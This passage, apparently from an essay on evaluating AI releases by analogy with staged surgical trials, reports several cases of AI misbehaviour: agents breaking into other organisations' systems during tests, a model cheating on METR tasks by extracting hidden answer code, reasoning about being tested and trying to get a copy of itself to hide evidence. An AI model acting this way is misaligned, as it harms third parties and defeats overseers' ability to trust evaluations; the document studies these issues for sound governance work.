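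Volunteers cannot consent on behalf of the other people a model may harm. Someone who has never used a model may lose their savings to a fraudster who used one to write convincing messages. Hugging Face did not agree to take part in OpenAI's cybersecurity test, but the agents in the test broke into its systems. By contrast, the person most likely to be hurt by a new hernia repair is the patient who chose it and hopes to benefit from it.

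When the danger is misuse, the number of users is a poor measure of exposure, and who gets access matters more. One customer in a preview of a hundred could attack thousands of companies. Attackers can also keep trying. If a request has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding, a million attempts give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Jones and colleagues found in experiments that an attacker who asked enough different questions could become almost certain to obtain harmful information, even when no single question worked reliably.

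Stage-gating also exposes a few early patients to possible harm so that many later ones may avoid it. This makes sense only if the early harm stays small. Carpenter and Ezell raise this problem for any AI regulation that relies on learning from experience, because the most severe harms could leave conditions that are hard to escape. If a single case could be catastrophic, no first stage is small enough, and the evidence has to come from tests in which the harm cannot occur.

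A gate is still possible without individual consent. Roberts and colleagues explain that when patients arrive unconscious after an accident and cannot agree to join a trial, surgeons may ask a research ethics board to waive consent, and the board may refuse. Governments likewise license nuclear reactors on behalf of nearby residents who have not each accepted the risks. In both cases, a body outside the project decides for people who cannot. The lack of an independent decider is more serious for AI than for surgery, because a patient can still turn down an operation that no committee has reviewed, while a victim of AI-assisted fraud has no comparable chance to refuse.

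Whoever decides would also need authority across national borders. A new operation that only American hospitals permit puts no patient in a British hospital at risk, but a model released only in the United States could help someone there attack a British company. Carpenter and Ezell therefore expect common rules between countries to matter far more for AI than for medicines.

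## No fixed list of uses to test for

The trial of the invented hernia repair tested whether a tissue flap causes less chronic pain than mesh in people with a groin hernia who are not very obese. That question specifies a condition, a type of patient and an alternative treatment. A developer about to release a general-purpose model cannot write a comparable question, because nobody knows everything customers will do with the model.

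### Indication, intended use, off-label use and foreseeable misuse

An indication is the condition and type of patient for which a treatment is meant and tested. Intended use is a broader term. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) defines it for medical AI as the use that a system's developers state, which regulators rely on to classify the system. It includes the condition and the patients, as well as who will use the system, where, and how it works. The EU's AI Act has a similar term, "intended purpose". Under the definition in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a provider's advertising, instructions and technical documents all count towards the intended purpose.

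Off-label use means using an approved product outside its approved indication. American doctors, for example, prescribe the heart drug propranolol for stage fright when they judge that it will help a particular patient. This is legal and often sensible. The AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that a provider could expect from ordinary human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The user need not mean any harm. For example, a tired doctor might ask for a drug dose from a program sold for drafting doctors' letters.

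A use can only be off-label, or a misuse, if somebody has stated the proper use. A new operation has no official label, so a surgeon who offers the flap to very obese patients is not going off-label in the legal sense. Colleagues can still recognise indication creep, because the trial had a stated indication. When a company advertises its chatbot for anything, it is hard to say what would count as creep.

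### What an indication gives a trial

The surgeons know from the flap's indication whom to enrol and what to compare the flap with, since most surgeons already treat groin hernias with mesh. They can choose an outcome that matters to these patients, chronic pain at one year, and work out how many patients they need. If they expect the flap to reduce chronic pain from 12 per cent of patients to 5 per cent, 300 patients in each group give them an 87 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They can also decide in advance when to stop, for instance if hernias return twice as often after the flap. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the number of people with a disease often limits the population in which a drug's risks need evaluating.

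Much medical AI has an indication too. *The Clinical Practice Integration of Artificial Intelligence (CPI-AI) framework* (2024) adapts IDEAL's stages to software for orthopaedic surgeons. Its example is a program that predicts from the first X-ray whether a broken collarbone will fail to heal without surgery. Developers train the program on X-rays of patients whose outcomes they know, then test it on X-rays from elsewhere. In the fracture clinic, the program first runs silently, without affecting treatment, and then doctors start using its predictions. Finally, a randomised trial compares care with and without the program, perhaps by the share of patients whose bones heal. At every step, the researchers know which patients to study and what counts as success.

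### Testing 2,500 combinations

Suppose a developer tries to test a general-purpose model in the same way. It lists 50 uses (such as summarising contracts and explaining blood tests), 10 groups of users (such as nurses and teenagers) and 5 languages, which makes 50 × 10 × 5 = 2,500 combinations. By the rule of three, ruling out a failure rate above 1 per cent for one combination takes 300 cases without a failure, so testing them all takes 750,000 cases. If an expert needs ten minutes to check each answer, that is 125,000 hours, or about a year's work for 70 people.

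Even then the results would be hard to interpret. If the true failure rate in every cell were one in 1,000, well within the limit, each cell would still have a 26 per cent chance of at least one failure in its 300 cases. About 650 cells would miss the standard by chance and need further testing.

The developer could ignore the cells and test a random sample of all conversations. Three hundred cases without a failure would then rule out an overall failure rate above 1 per cent, however many uses there were, but the model could still fail often in one cell. Suppose it gives dangerous answers to a fifth of Bengali-speaking parents who ask about a child's fever, and never fails anyone else. If all the cells get equal use, the overall failure rate is only one in 12,500. The developer also cannot draw such a sample until people are using the model, although a limited release would provide one.

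A better compromise is to borrow evidence from neighbouring cells. A model that summarises contracts well in French probably does so in Spanish, and assumptions like this could let a statistician test far fewer than 750,000 cases. But the assumptions are sometimes wrong. *The CPI-AI framework* describes a widely accepted program, built into the Epic system for patient records, that warns doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers tested it on patients from outside the original data, it missed a significant number of cases and raised many false alarms, even though it had only one use. The developer of the general-purpose model also chose the 50 uses itself, and customers will think of others for which the developer has no evidence.

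### A surgical robot, a note-taker and a chat window

The surgical robot is also a general-purpose machine. Surgeons at first used robots mainly in urology and gynaecology, and now use them in nearly every specialty that operates through small incisions. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Health technology assessment of surgical robots*, argue that assessment methods designed for a single indication do not suit such a machine. Its cost, which can exceed $2 million, is hard to assign, and assessors who charge all of it to one type of operation get a biased result.

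Surgical robots can still go through stages because regulators can clear them for one operation at a time. *Regulating Digital Surgery to Balance Safety and Innovation* (Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues), a draft paper from an American surgeons' society, gives two examples: the MIRA robot for removing part of the colon and the Versius robot for removing gallbladders. Researchers can also run trials on one operation at a time. The ROLARR trial compared robotic with ordinary keyhole surgery for rectal cancer and found no significant advantage for the robot, although Zhang and colleagues note that hospitals have kept adopting robots since. Engineers can test the arms and camera once for all operations, and surgeons can then collect separate evidence on each. The list of operations is long, but a surgeon chooses from it before each patient reaches the operating table.

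A general-purpose model sold as a medical note-taker is easier still to test. The product listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. Researchers can enrol doctors, compare the drafts with notes that doctors write themselves, and measure how many allergies the drafts omit and how many minutes they save. A hospital can stop the trial if serious omissions exceed a set limit. Researchers have already run at least one randomised trial of such products. The model's other abilities, such as writing poetry, do not matter if doctors cannot use them through the product.

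If the same model is offered as a general chatbot, a user may describe chest pain to it at midnight. A trial could compare its advice with a doctor's, with a web search or with no advice at all, and the right comparison depends on what this user would otherwise have done. Testers can still study a popular use such as checking symptoms, for example by recruiting people with symptoms and counting how often the model misses a warning sign or frightens somebody needlessly. But they would learn little from the results about how well the model helps someone with a will.

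A model can therefore have an indication, or defined intended use, in one product and none in another. Because its possible uses are open-ended, a gate can't establish that the model is safe for everything, but it could still assess the model's safety in one product or for one popular use.

### Staged evaluation of clinical AI

DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline that Vasey and colleagues published in 2022, already applies part of IDEAL to medical AI. It covers studies in which a program that advises doctors or patients, and has done well on stored data, first influences the care of real people. The IDEAL Collaboration's *DECIDE-AI* compares these studies to stages 2a and 2b, in which surgeons refine an operation and other surgeons learn it. Vasey and colleagues consulted 151 experts from 18 countries in two rounds of questionnaires. A 16-member group then settled on 27 items that every report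 of such a study should include, 17 of them specific to AI.

Under one item, researchers must state the program's intended use. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reprints a version that requires them to name the medical condition, current practice, the intended patients and users, and the program's place in their care. Other parts of the guideline are more flexible. Researchers need not include a comparison group, because a small early study can rarely show whether a program works better than existing care. The experts disagreed mostly about other matters, including whether developers may change the program during the study. Vasey and colleagues accept such changes at this early stage if the developers make them safely and report them openly, much as IDEAL lets surgeons adjust a technique in stage 2a.

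DECIDE-AI clarifies the question a gate should answer and improves the record used to answer it, but it doesn't give anyone the job of deciding whether a program passes. Vasey and colleagues warn that a study can follow the guideline and still be badly designed, and no hospital or regulator has to refuse a program because its developers ignored the guideline. The guideline also applies to a general-purpose model only after someone has chosen a medical use for it.

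*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) proposes starting earlier, with the base model. Developers would test its general medical knowledge and its behaviour in dangerous situations before anyone builds it into an application. They would then test each product separately, ending with silent trials, clinical pilots or a staged rollout, and monitor it after release. All three phases would use multiple-choice questions, a second model that grades answers against written criteria, and expert reviewers.

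Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues decide what to test in a product by borrowing the "critical user journey" from software design. A journey specifies a user, a goal and the steps between them, such as a doctor drafting a discharge summary or a member of the public checking symptoms. It serves many of the same purposes as an indication, because testers can use it to decide whom to study and which harm to look for. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues also want testers to try common misuses, including relying on a product for things it was not meant to do. But testing only the important journeys leaves others untested, and they describe the number of possible health interactions as "factorially infinite".

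The proposal has no trial results, and 31 of its 33 authors work at Google, which sells such models. It leaves clinical and development teams to set the passing mark for each product. A mark may be hard to apply, because two doctors rating the same answers commonly differ by 30 to 40 per cent or more. Still, testing the base model once and each use separately is a sensible way to divide the work, and close to how surgeons can test a robot.

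### Gating each application

These proposals suggest one way to handle open-ended use, which is to gate each application instead of the model. This would work well for the note-taker. A hospital could refuse to buy it until a pilot had gone well, and a failed pilot would not delay the same model's use in a translation service.

Application gates are weaker when people change what they use a product for. A doctor whose hospital has tested its note-taker may paste a patient's history into an ordinary chatbot at home. A criminal who uses a model to attack a company has no product to submit for review. Many deployers would also have to run the tests knowing less about the model than its developer does. The developer could share its base-model test results with them, but it would still have to account for its own most general application, the open chat window.

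### Gating by hazard

Developers can also start from the harm. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer must take extra precautions, whatever its customers intend to do with the model. OpenAI's High level in cybersecurity roughly covers models that remove existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, and Astra reached the Critical level above it. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones.

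Thresholds can replace much of what an indication provides. Testers specify an attacker with a certain level of skill instead of enrolling patients. They compare what the attacker can do with and without the model, and the outcome they look for is a working attack or a usable weapon design. The threshold also sets the point at which the developer should stop and add safeguards, as OpenAI did by limiting access to Astra's full cyber abilities after its Critical rating. Much of this testing can happen before any customer has access, which matters when a single case could be catastrophic.

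This approach suits hazards that depend little on context. Code that breaks into a bank works for anyone who runs it, whereas advice to take two aspirin may help one person and seriously harm another. If developers added thresholds for bad medical advice, bad legal advice and so on, they would have to ask who was seeking the advice and why, and would rebuild the table of 2,500 cells. Thresholds for cyberattacks and weapons could not have stopped the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, because flattery is unrelated to either. They also don't measure benefit, so developers cannot use them to judge whether a model is worth using in a fracture clinic.

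Deciding which models to test is also difficult. Critics find governments' definitions of dangerous general-purpose models too broad in some respects and too narrow in others, according to Carpenter and Ezell, who attribute the lack of clear risk measures partly to the models' generality.

### How the EU AI Act divides models from uses

The EU combines the two approaches. The first draft of its AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal commentary, explains that lawmakers added them as generative AI spread. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, those rules have applied since 2 August 2025. Developers must document their general-purpose models and have a copyright policy. Developers of the most capable models must also test them adversarially, reduce "systemic risks", report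 serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These duties apply whatever customers do with the model, and the European Commission enforces them.

A separate set of duties applies to high-risk systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends on its use. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that a system can qualify in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do. Or it may have a use on the Act's list, such as screening job applicants. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for the products.

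Since the second set of duties depends on intended purpose, a provider might try to avoid them by not stating one. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, if a provider presents a general-purpose system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes it. This would give developers a strong reason to narrow their claims, but the guidelines are still a draft and, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out, will not be binding even in their final form.

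Responsibility can also move to the customer, because under the Act anyone who changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on a provider's duties. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* gives a hypothetical example in which Microsoft forbids customers to use its Copilot assistant to filter job applications, but someone at a company uses it to screen CVs anyway. The company might then unknowingly become the provider of a high-risk system, responsible for a use that neither it nor Microsoft had tested.

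Many ordinary conversations fall outside both sets of duties. Asking a chatbot whether to leave a spouse is not a use on the high-risk list, and the Act mainly requires the provider to make clear that the person is talking to a machine. The definition of systemic risk mentions a model's reach and harm to public health, so a regulator might try to apply it to a model that flatters hundreds of millions of people. But the risk must also be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can flatter people too.

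## Versions that change faster than they can be evaluated

Even a well-chosen test is of little use if its subject has changed by the time the results are ready. To avoid this, IDEAL postpones the large comparative trial until surgeons have nearly stopped changing the technique. AI developers replace their leading models every few months and adjust them in between, so evaluators at an AI gate have to gather evidence quickly or rely partly on evidence about earlier versions.

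### Why the trial waits for a stable technique

In the invented hernia repair, the surgeons widened the flap after the hernia returned in their sixth patient. They could report one recurrence in 30 patients, but that figure would mix the wide flap with a narrow one that nobody will use again. If they counted only the last 12 patients, who all had the final operation, the true rate could be as high as 22 per cent even with no recurrences, and each further change that matters would restart the count. A randomised trial during stage 2a would have the same problem, because it would compare mesh with a mixture of flaps unless the surgeons stopped improving the flap.

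The Dutch team that removes the oesophagus through the neck operated on 75 patients between January 2021 and November 2023. *Minimally Invasive transCervical oEsophagectomy (MICE) for oesophageal cancer* lists the changes made during that period. The surgeons began monitoring the nerves that control the vocal cords, spared some neck muscles, and tried different cameras and a different order of steps. They also extended the operation from tumours in the upper and middle oesophagus to tumours anywhere in it. Vocal cord paralysis affected 33 patients (44 per cent), 30 of whom recovered within a year. Most recently, the team changed how it works around the left nerve, which should protect it better. The 44 per cent covers several variants of the operation, and nobody yet knows the rate for the latest one. The team wants a comparative trial, but has first joined surgeons in other countries to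 agree on a single procedure.

Its log was also thinner than planned. The team designed its form for every operation but completed only 18 forms.

Other surgeons' records have similar gaps. *Identifying and reporting modifications to surgical innovation* (Olivier, Elliott and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 104 studies that followed IDEAL and found 425 modifications in 76 of them: 283 to procedures, 94 to devices and 48 to the choice of patients. (The total includes 56 cases in which surgeons switched to another operation or gave up, which most people would not call a change of technique.) Thirty of the forty-odd stage 2a studies reported modifications, compared with 4 of the 12 at stage 2b. The lower share at stage 2b could mean that techniques had settled down or that surgeons had stopped reporting changes. Only six studies reported whether a modification was planned, and only two described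 any as major or minor. Some descriptions were as vague as "The intervention needed to be refined".

Olivier and colleagues conclude that without proper reporting it may be hard to tell when a technique has become stable enough for a trial. They included only papers that named IDEAL in the title or abstract, so surgeons in general probably keep worse records than those whose work they reviewed.

### New models every ten to twelve weeks

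Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Fable 5.1 on 1 September. It announced Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not stay well enough within its authorised scope, and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (Bloomberg, 2026). The gaps between versions were about 12 and 10 weeks for Anthropic and 11 weeks for OpenAI. On the research institute Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, models hold first place for a median of about seven weeks. A trial that measured its main outcome after a year, as the hernia trial did, would outlast four or five versions.

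Developers also make smaller changes between releases. Anthropic altered one of Fable 5's safeguards within two days of the launch, according to the change log in the model's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of the model. OpenAI added two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 22 September, and 15 days later it published a separate card for an update to them, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). OpenAI also warns in the Astra card that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched.

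Even on a single day, one product name can refer to two models. When Fable 5's filters flagged a question, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 might answer instead. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers could not readily tell which model had answered.

### How long outside testers get

Most of the figures below come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that quotes system cards and testers' reports. Its compiler gathered the entries with an AI model and only spot-checked them. The access dates for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 match those on the models' pages published by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. The Mythos 5.1 figure is from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share weights. The last figure is from the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, an organisation that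 tests models for biological dangers.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Documented time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
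| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 working days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | SecureBio | 18 days from first access to final report |

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. None of the tests in the table lasted that long. The table may not be typical, because developers do not always disclose how long outside testers had. Developers' own staff can also start testing much earlier.

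A short test can still find a serious fault. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. With the outer filters off, an early variant rarely refused the requests in a biosecurity test about evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused them all. The variants with full safeguards had refused throughout.

Testing found a weakness in GPT-5.5's protection against cyberattacks, which OpenAI claimed to have fixed. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute was unable to verify the final configuration, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked when the model was released. Forbidding such fixes would defeat the purpose of testing, but somebody has to examine the corrected version before its release.

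Some evaluations need more time than testers get. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in models, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long. METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not use the results to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. In the passage Anthropic reprints, METR judged the model unlikely to be able to automate research projects lasting several weeks, but wanted more time, tests and information to give a confident answer.

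### Which changes should reopen a gate

When a developer changes a model, it makes more sense to repeat the tests whose earlier results the change could have overturned than to send every edited version back to the first stage. If developers had to start over after each edit, they could never finish testing, and they would have a reason to put off repairs. They could avoid a rule that applied only to models with new names by keeping the old name.

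Nearly all the findings from evaluating one model could fail to hold for a new model trained from scratch. Developers usually train a new model to do things the old one could not, so the new model should go through the whole gate evaluation again.

Further training of existing weights is harder to judge because small changes can have wide effects. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic without changing its name. Rules with a trigger such as "substantial modification", the phrase in the American AI Security Act, have to account for updates like this. Testers should at least repeat the tests of behaviour and safeguards, as well as the tests of dangerous abilities if the new training could plausibly have improved those abilities.

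Editing a model's instructions can change its safety results, even when the edit looks minor and a developer can reverse it in minutes. Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better when Anthropic tested it with the safety instructions used on its own website, so a deployer who replaces those instructions cannot rely on the better result. Testers don't need to measure the model's knowledge of chemistry again after an edit to the instructions, but they should repeat any test that the instructions helped it pass.

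Changed tools or filters can matter as much as new weights. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 differ only in their safeguards, yet Anthropic judges that Fable's filters reduce its performance on cyberattack tasks to nearly that of Opus 4.8. Removing the filters would therefore call for a new decision on cybersecurity, even with no further training. New tools can also call for a new decision. On 29 September OpenAI added "dots", always-on agents powered by GPT-6 Astra, to the model's card. An agent that works unattended all day can make mistakes that a chatbot cannot, so tests of the chatbot do not cover them.

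Surgeons would recognise much of this. They can change the stitch without reconsidering which patients to treat, but they do have to reconsider that when they offer the flap to very obese patients, even if the technique stays the same.

### Evidence that carries over

When versions change rapidly, testers seldom have to evaluate each new one from scratch, because they can use evidence from the previous version. Suppose they have seen 3,000 conversations with the old version without a certain failure, and want to rule out a failure rate above one in 1,000 in the new one. Starting from scratch would take another 3,000 conversations. If they count each old conversation as half a new one, they need only 1,500 more. But choosing that weight requires a judgement about how similar the two versions are, which testers cannot make from the old conversations alone.

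Developers already reason this way. When Anthropic assessed whether Opus 4.7 and 4.8 could dramatically speed up AI research, it relied on a limit "inherited" from a more capable model. If the stronger model could not speed up research that much, the weaker ones presumably could not either. Mythos 5 was stronger than any earlier Claude model, so Anthropic assessed it directly.

The inference is reasonable, but it depends on ranking the models correctly. In one of Anthropic's tests, models try to speed up the training of a small language model. Opus 4.7 averaged a 51-fold speedup and the newer Opus 4.8 averaged 33-fold, although 4.8's best attempts came close to 4.7's. Opus 4.8 usually stopped after one round of improvements, which partly explains its lower average. It might do better if a user told it to keep trying.

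The test has to stay fixed too. Anthropic first published a 35-fold improvement for Opus 4.7, but the score rose to 51 when the company reran the test on a single type of processor. Comparing one version's old score with another's new score would have been misleading.

Evidence about safeguards carries over to a new version less well than evidence about abilities, because a more capable model can be easier to misuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in the review *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was less resistant to jailbreaks. OpenAI adjusted the model's refusals of high-risk requests in response. A developer that had relied on the older model's jailbreak results would have missed the decline.

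Small changes can also add up. If each of five updates raises a failure rate by a fifth, the final rate is about two and a half times the first, even though no single comparison with the previous version may look alarming. Testers can catch this by comparing each new version with the last one that passed the full gate.

A new version also has a shorter record of use. Anthropic reused most of its August argument about misalignment risk for Mythos 5.1, but acknowledged that its evidence was somewhat weaker because staff had used the new model less.

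### Approving a range of changes in advance

American device law has a second answer, the predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer sets out changes to a device before making them. The FDA has had explicit authority to approve these plans since the end of 2022. Under its guidance on AI devices, a plan should include a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol and the device keeps its intended use.

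The program that predicts which broken collarbones will fail to heal would suit such a plan. Its makers could propose to retrain it every six months on X-rays from more hospitals, and to release each update only if it missed no more of the fractures that failed to heal than the approved version did on a fixed set of X-rays. The regulator would judge this procedure once instead of every update.

A medical note-taker built on a general-purpose model could have a similar plan for edits to its instructions, and a developer could have one for adjusting filters. A new frontier model is a poor candidate, because nobody can describe in advance all the abilities it will gain. A plan also works only if it includes the right tests. Even under an approved plan for retraining GPT-4o on users' ratings, OpenAI's flattering version would have passed a protocol that did not test for flattery.

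### The pace is a choice

The third answer is that developers decide when to release. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra and released a successor nearly two months later. It also paused training of its most capable systems and, as Bloomberg reports, resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access. A surgeon cannot make hernias return sooner to speed up a trial, but a developer can delay a finished model by another month to allow more time for evaluation.

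A developer can give outside testers four weeks with each version without making fewer releases per year, if it trains the next version in the meantime. Each release would come up to four weeks later. The testers would need enough staff, and the developer would have to limit changes to the version being tested to repairs.

If a leading model usually stays in first place for about seven weeks, a developer that waits four weeks while its rivals do not could lose more than half of its time in the lead. Bloomberg describes Anthropic and OpenAI as being in a "heated battle" for business customers, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's stock market debut. Each company would find it easier to accept a waiting period if it also applied to the other.

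Four weeks would not be enough for harms that take a year to appear. For those, a developer could keep one version unchanged for one group of users while everyone else received updates. A hospital might prefer a year-old version of a note-taking tool with trial results to a newer version without them. The hospital would miss some improvements, and the developer would have to keep the old version running and fix its security faults, but the trial results would apply to the version the hospital was using.

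## Capabilities found after release, and harm done before it

Four extra weeks of testing before each release would be useful only if testers could discover what a model can do in that time, and if the model did no harm during the tests. Neither condition is guaranteed, because people sometimes discover a model's abilities only after its release, and during 2026 four developers acknowledged that models under test had broken into other organisations' systems. A gate at release may miss abilities discovered later, and it cannot prevent break-ins that happen during testing.

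### Late harm and late capability

Suppose a hip implant contains a part that wears out after about ten years. A two-year trial will miss the fault however many patients it enrolls, because the part will not yet have hurt anyone. Engineers might find the fault with a machine that imitates years of walking. Otherwise, surgeons have to wait for the first failures and then use a registry to trace the other patients. A chatbot could also cause this kind of late harm, for instance if students who relied on it for years turned out to have learned less than others.

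A late capability is something a model could already do when it was released, but that nobody had discovered. Suppose a model fails every test of breaking into company networks. Six months after release, a hobbyist writes a program that helps the model keep track of long tasks, and the model succeeds with the same weights. Testers could have found the ability in the first week if they had written a similar program, so a longer wait would have helped only if they had used the time to try harder.

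The danger also spreads differently. Implants wear out one patient at a time, so surgeons who watch a registry can see a pattern before most of the parts fail. But the hobbyist's program works at once for everyone who downloads it, and if the model has open weights, the model's developer cannot stop them.

### One model, two scores

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools, added software or further training. If a model succeeds at a task in testing, it has the ability, but failure doesn't prove that it lacks the ability, because the testers may have elicited it badly.

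GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how large the effect can be. The benchmark is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. Testers connect a model to the games through a harness, software that shows the model the state of the game and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores from the same day, 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

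The lower score comes from a standard harness that treats every company's models alike. Between moves, it keeps only the notes the model selects. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories so that the model can still use them.

Those two scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons. At the setting that produced 99.9 per cent, Astra scored 54.8 per cent with the standard harness, so comparing the best scores understates the difference the software made. At the "low" setting, it scored 17.5 per cent with the standard harness and 98.0 per cent with the other.

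ARC Prize publishes both results because the standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, while the other harness shows what Astra can do with its developer's tools. The higher score is more relevant to a release decision, since customers and attackers will use whatever works best. If a similar test measured skill at cyberattacks and a developer had set the danger level at 70 per cent, Astra's score on the standard harness would have been well below it.

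A test can underrate a product in the form its developer already offers. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the benchmark's public games. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves when the record grew too long. The score rose to 38.3 per cent when OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but if customers had those settings and the testers did not, the testers measured a weaker system than the one customers used.

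### Improvements that other people add

Researchers knew about this problem well before Astra. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed five kinds of improvement that people can make to a finished model:

- teaching it to use tools, such as a web browser
- better prompting
- scaffolding, which is software that organises the model's work
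- having it produce several answers and selecting the best
- generating new data for further training

Davidson and colleagues compared the improvements by how much more computing power in training would have produced the same gain. Most were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than twentyfold. Further training to add such an improvement typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. The review included no experiments of its own, and its figures describe models that are now old, so they are a poor guide to the size of the gain today.

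They do show why a rule based on training compute alone can miss a model. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations is below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵. After an improvement equivalent to five times the training compute, it could perform on some tasks like a model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

Davidson and colleagues also warned that these improvements would be hard to govern because many people could make them. Before release, a developer can test its model with the best tools available, but not with tools invented later. It can leave a safety margin by adding safeguards when a model nears a danger threshold, before the model crosses it. It can also repeat the relevant tests when somebody publishes a much better technique, even if the model has not changed.

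### Three readings of one time horizon

Testers sometimes cannot decide what a model did. METR's time horizon for a model is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) tried to measure it for GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested using the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

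| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

Each way of handling the cheating attempts can be defended. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task properly, so METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. But the model might have completed the task honestly if it couldn't cheat, and finding the loophole also takes skill. Leaving out those attempts removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

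METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, because OpenAI had shared other test scores and the model was unlikely to be far ahead of the long-term trend. That judgement is reasonable, but it relies on the model resembling its predecessors. The same reasoning would be least reliable for a model that departs from the trend, which is the kind of model that most needs a gate.

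### Models that recognise a test

A tissue flap heals the same way whether or not the patient is in a trial, although a surgeon may take more care when colleagues are recording the results. A model, however, can behave differently when there are signs that it is being tested. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning a good deal about its evaluation environment. A model that behaves well only when its surroundings look like a test will behave worse after release than its earlier results suggest.

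METR was somewhat reassured that the model's cheating was easy to see, because OpenAI would probably also have noticed something worse. METR would be more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, because it might have learned to avoid detection. The incidents OpenAI shared included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR says that testers who see a model only shortly before release cannot rule out hidden misbehavior, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

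A model may also make the opposite mistake and do something harmful in the real world while reasoning that it is only in a test. This happened in several of the 2026 break-ins at Anthropic, whose models had been told they were in a simulation. Anthropic later rebuilt part of one incident as an artificial exercise for an assessment. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of attempts, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30 per cent.

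In the rebuilt version of the Mythos 5 incident, the two newer models acted harmfully only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. The result is hard to interpret because they were right. In a real network, they might have stopped, or they might have wrongly concluded that it was simulated too and acted the same way. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the figures to the real world. More realistic tests would settle the question better, but they would also be more dangerous, especially with a live internet connection.

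### Procedures extended to new patients

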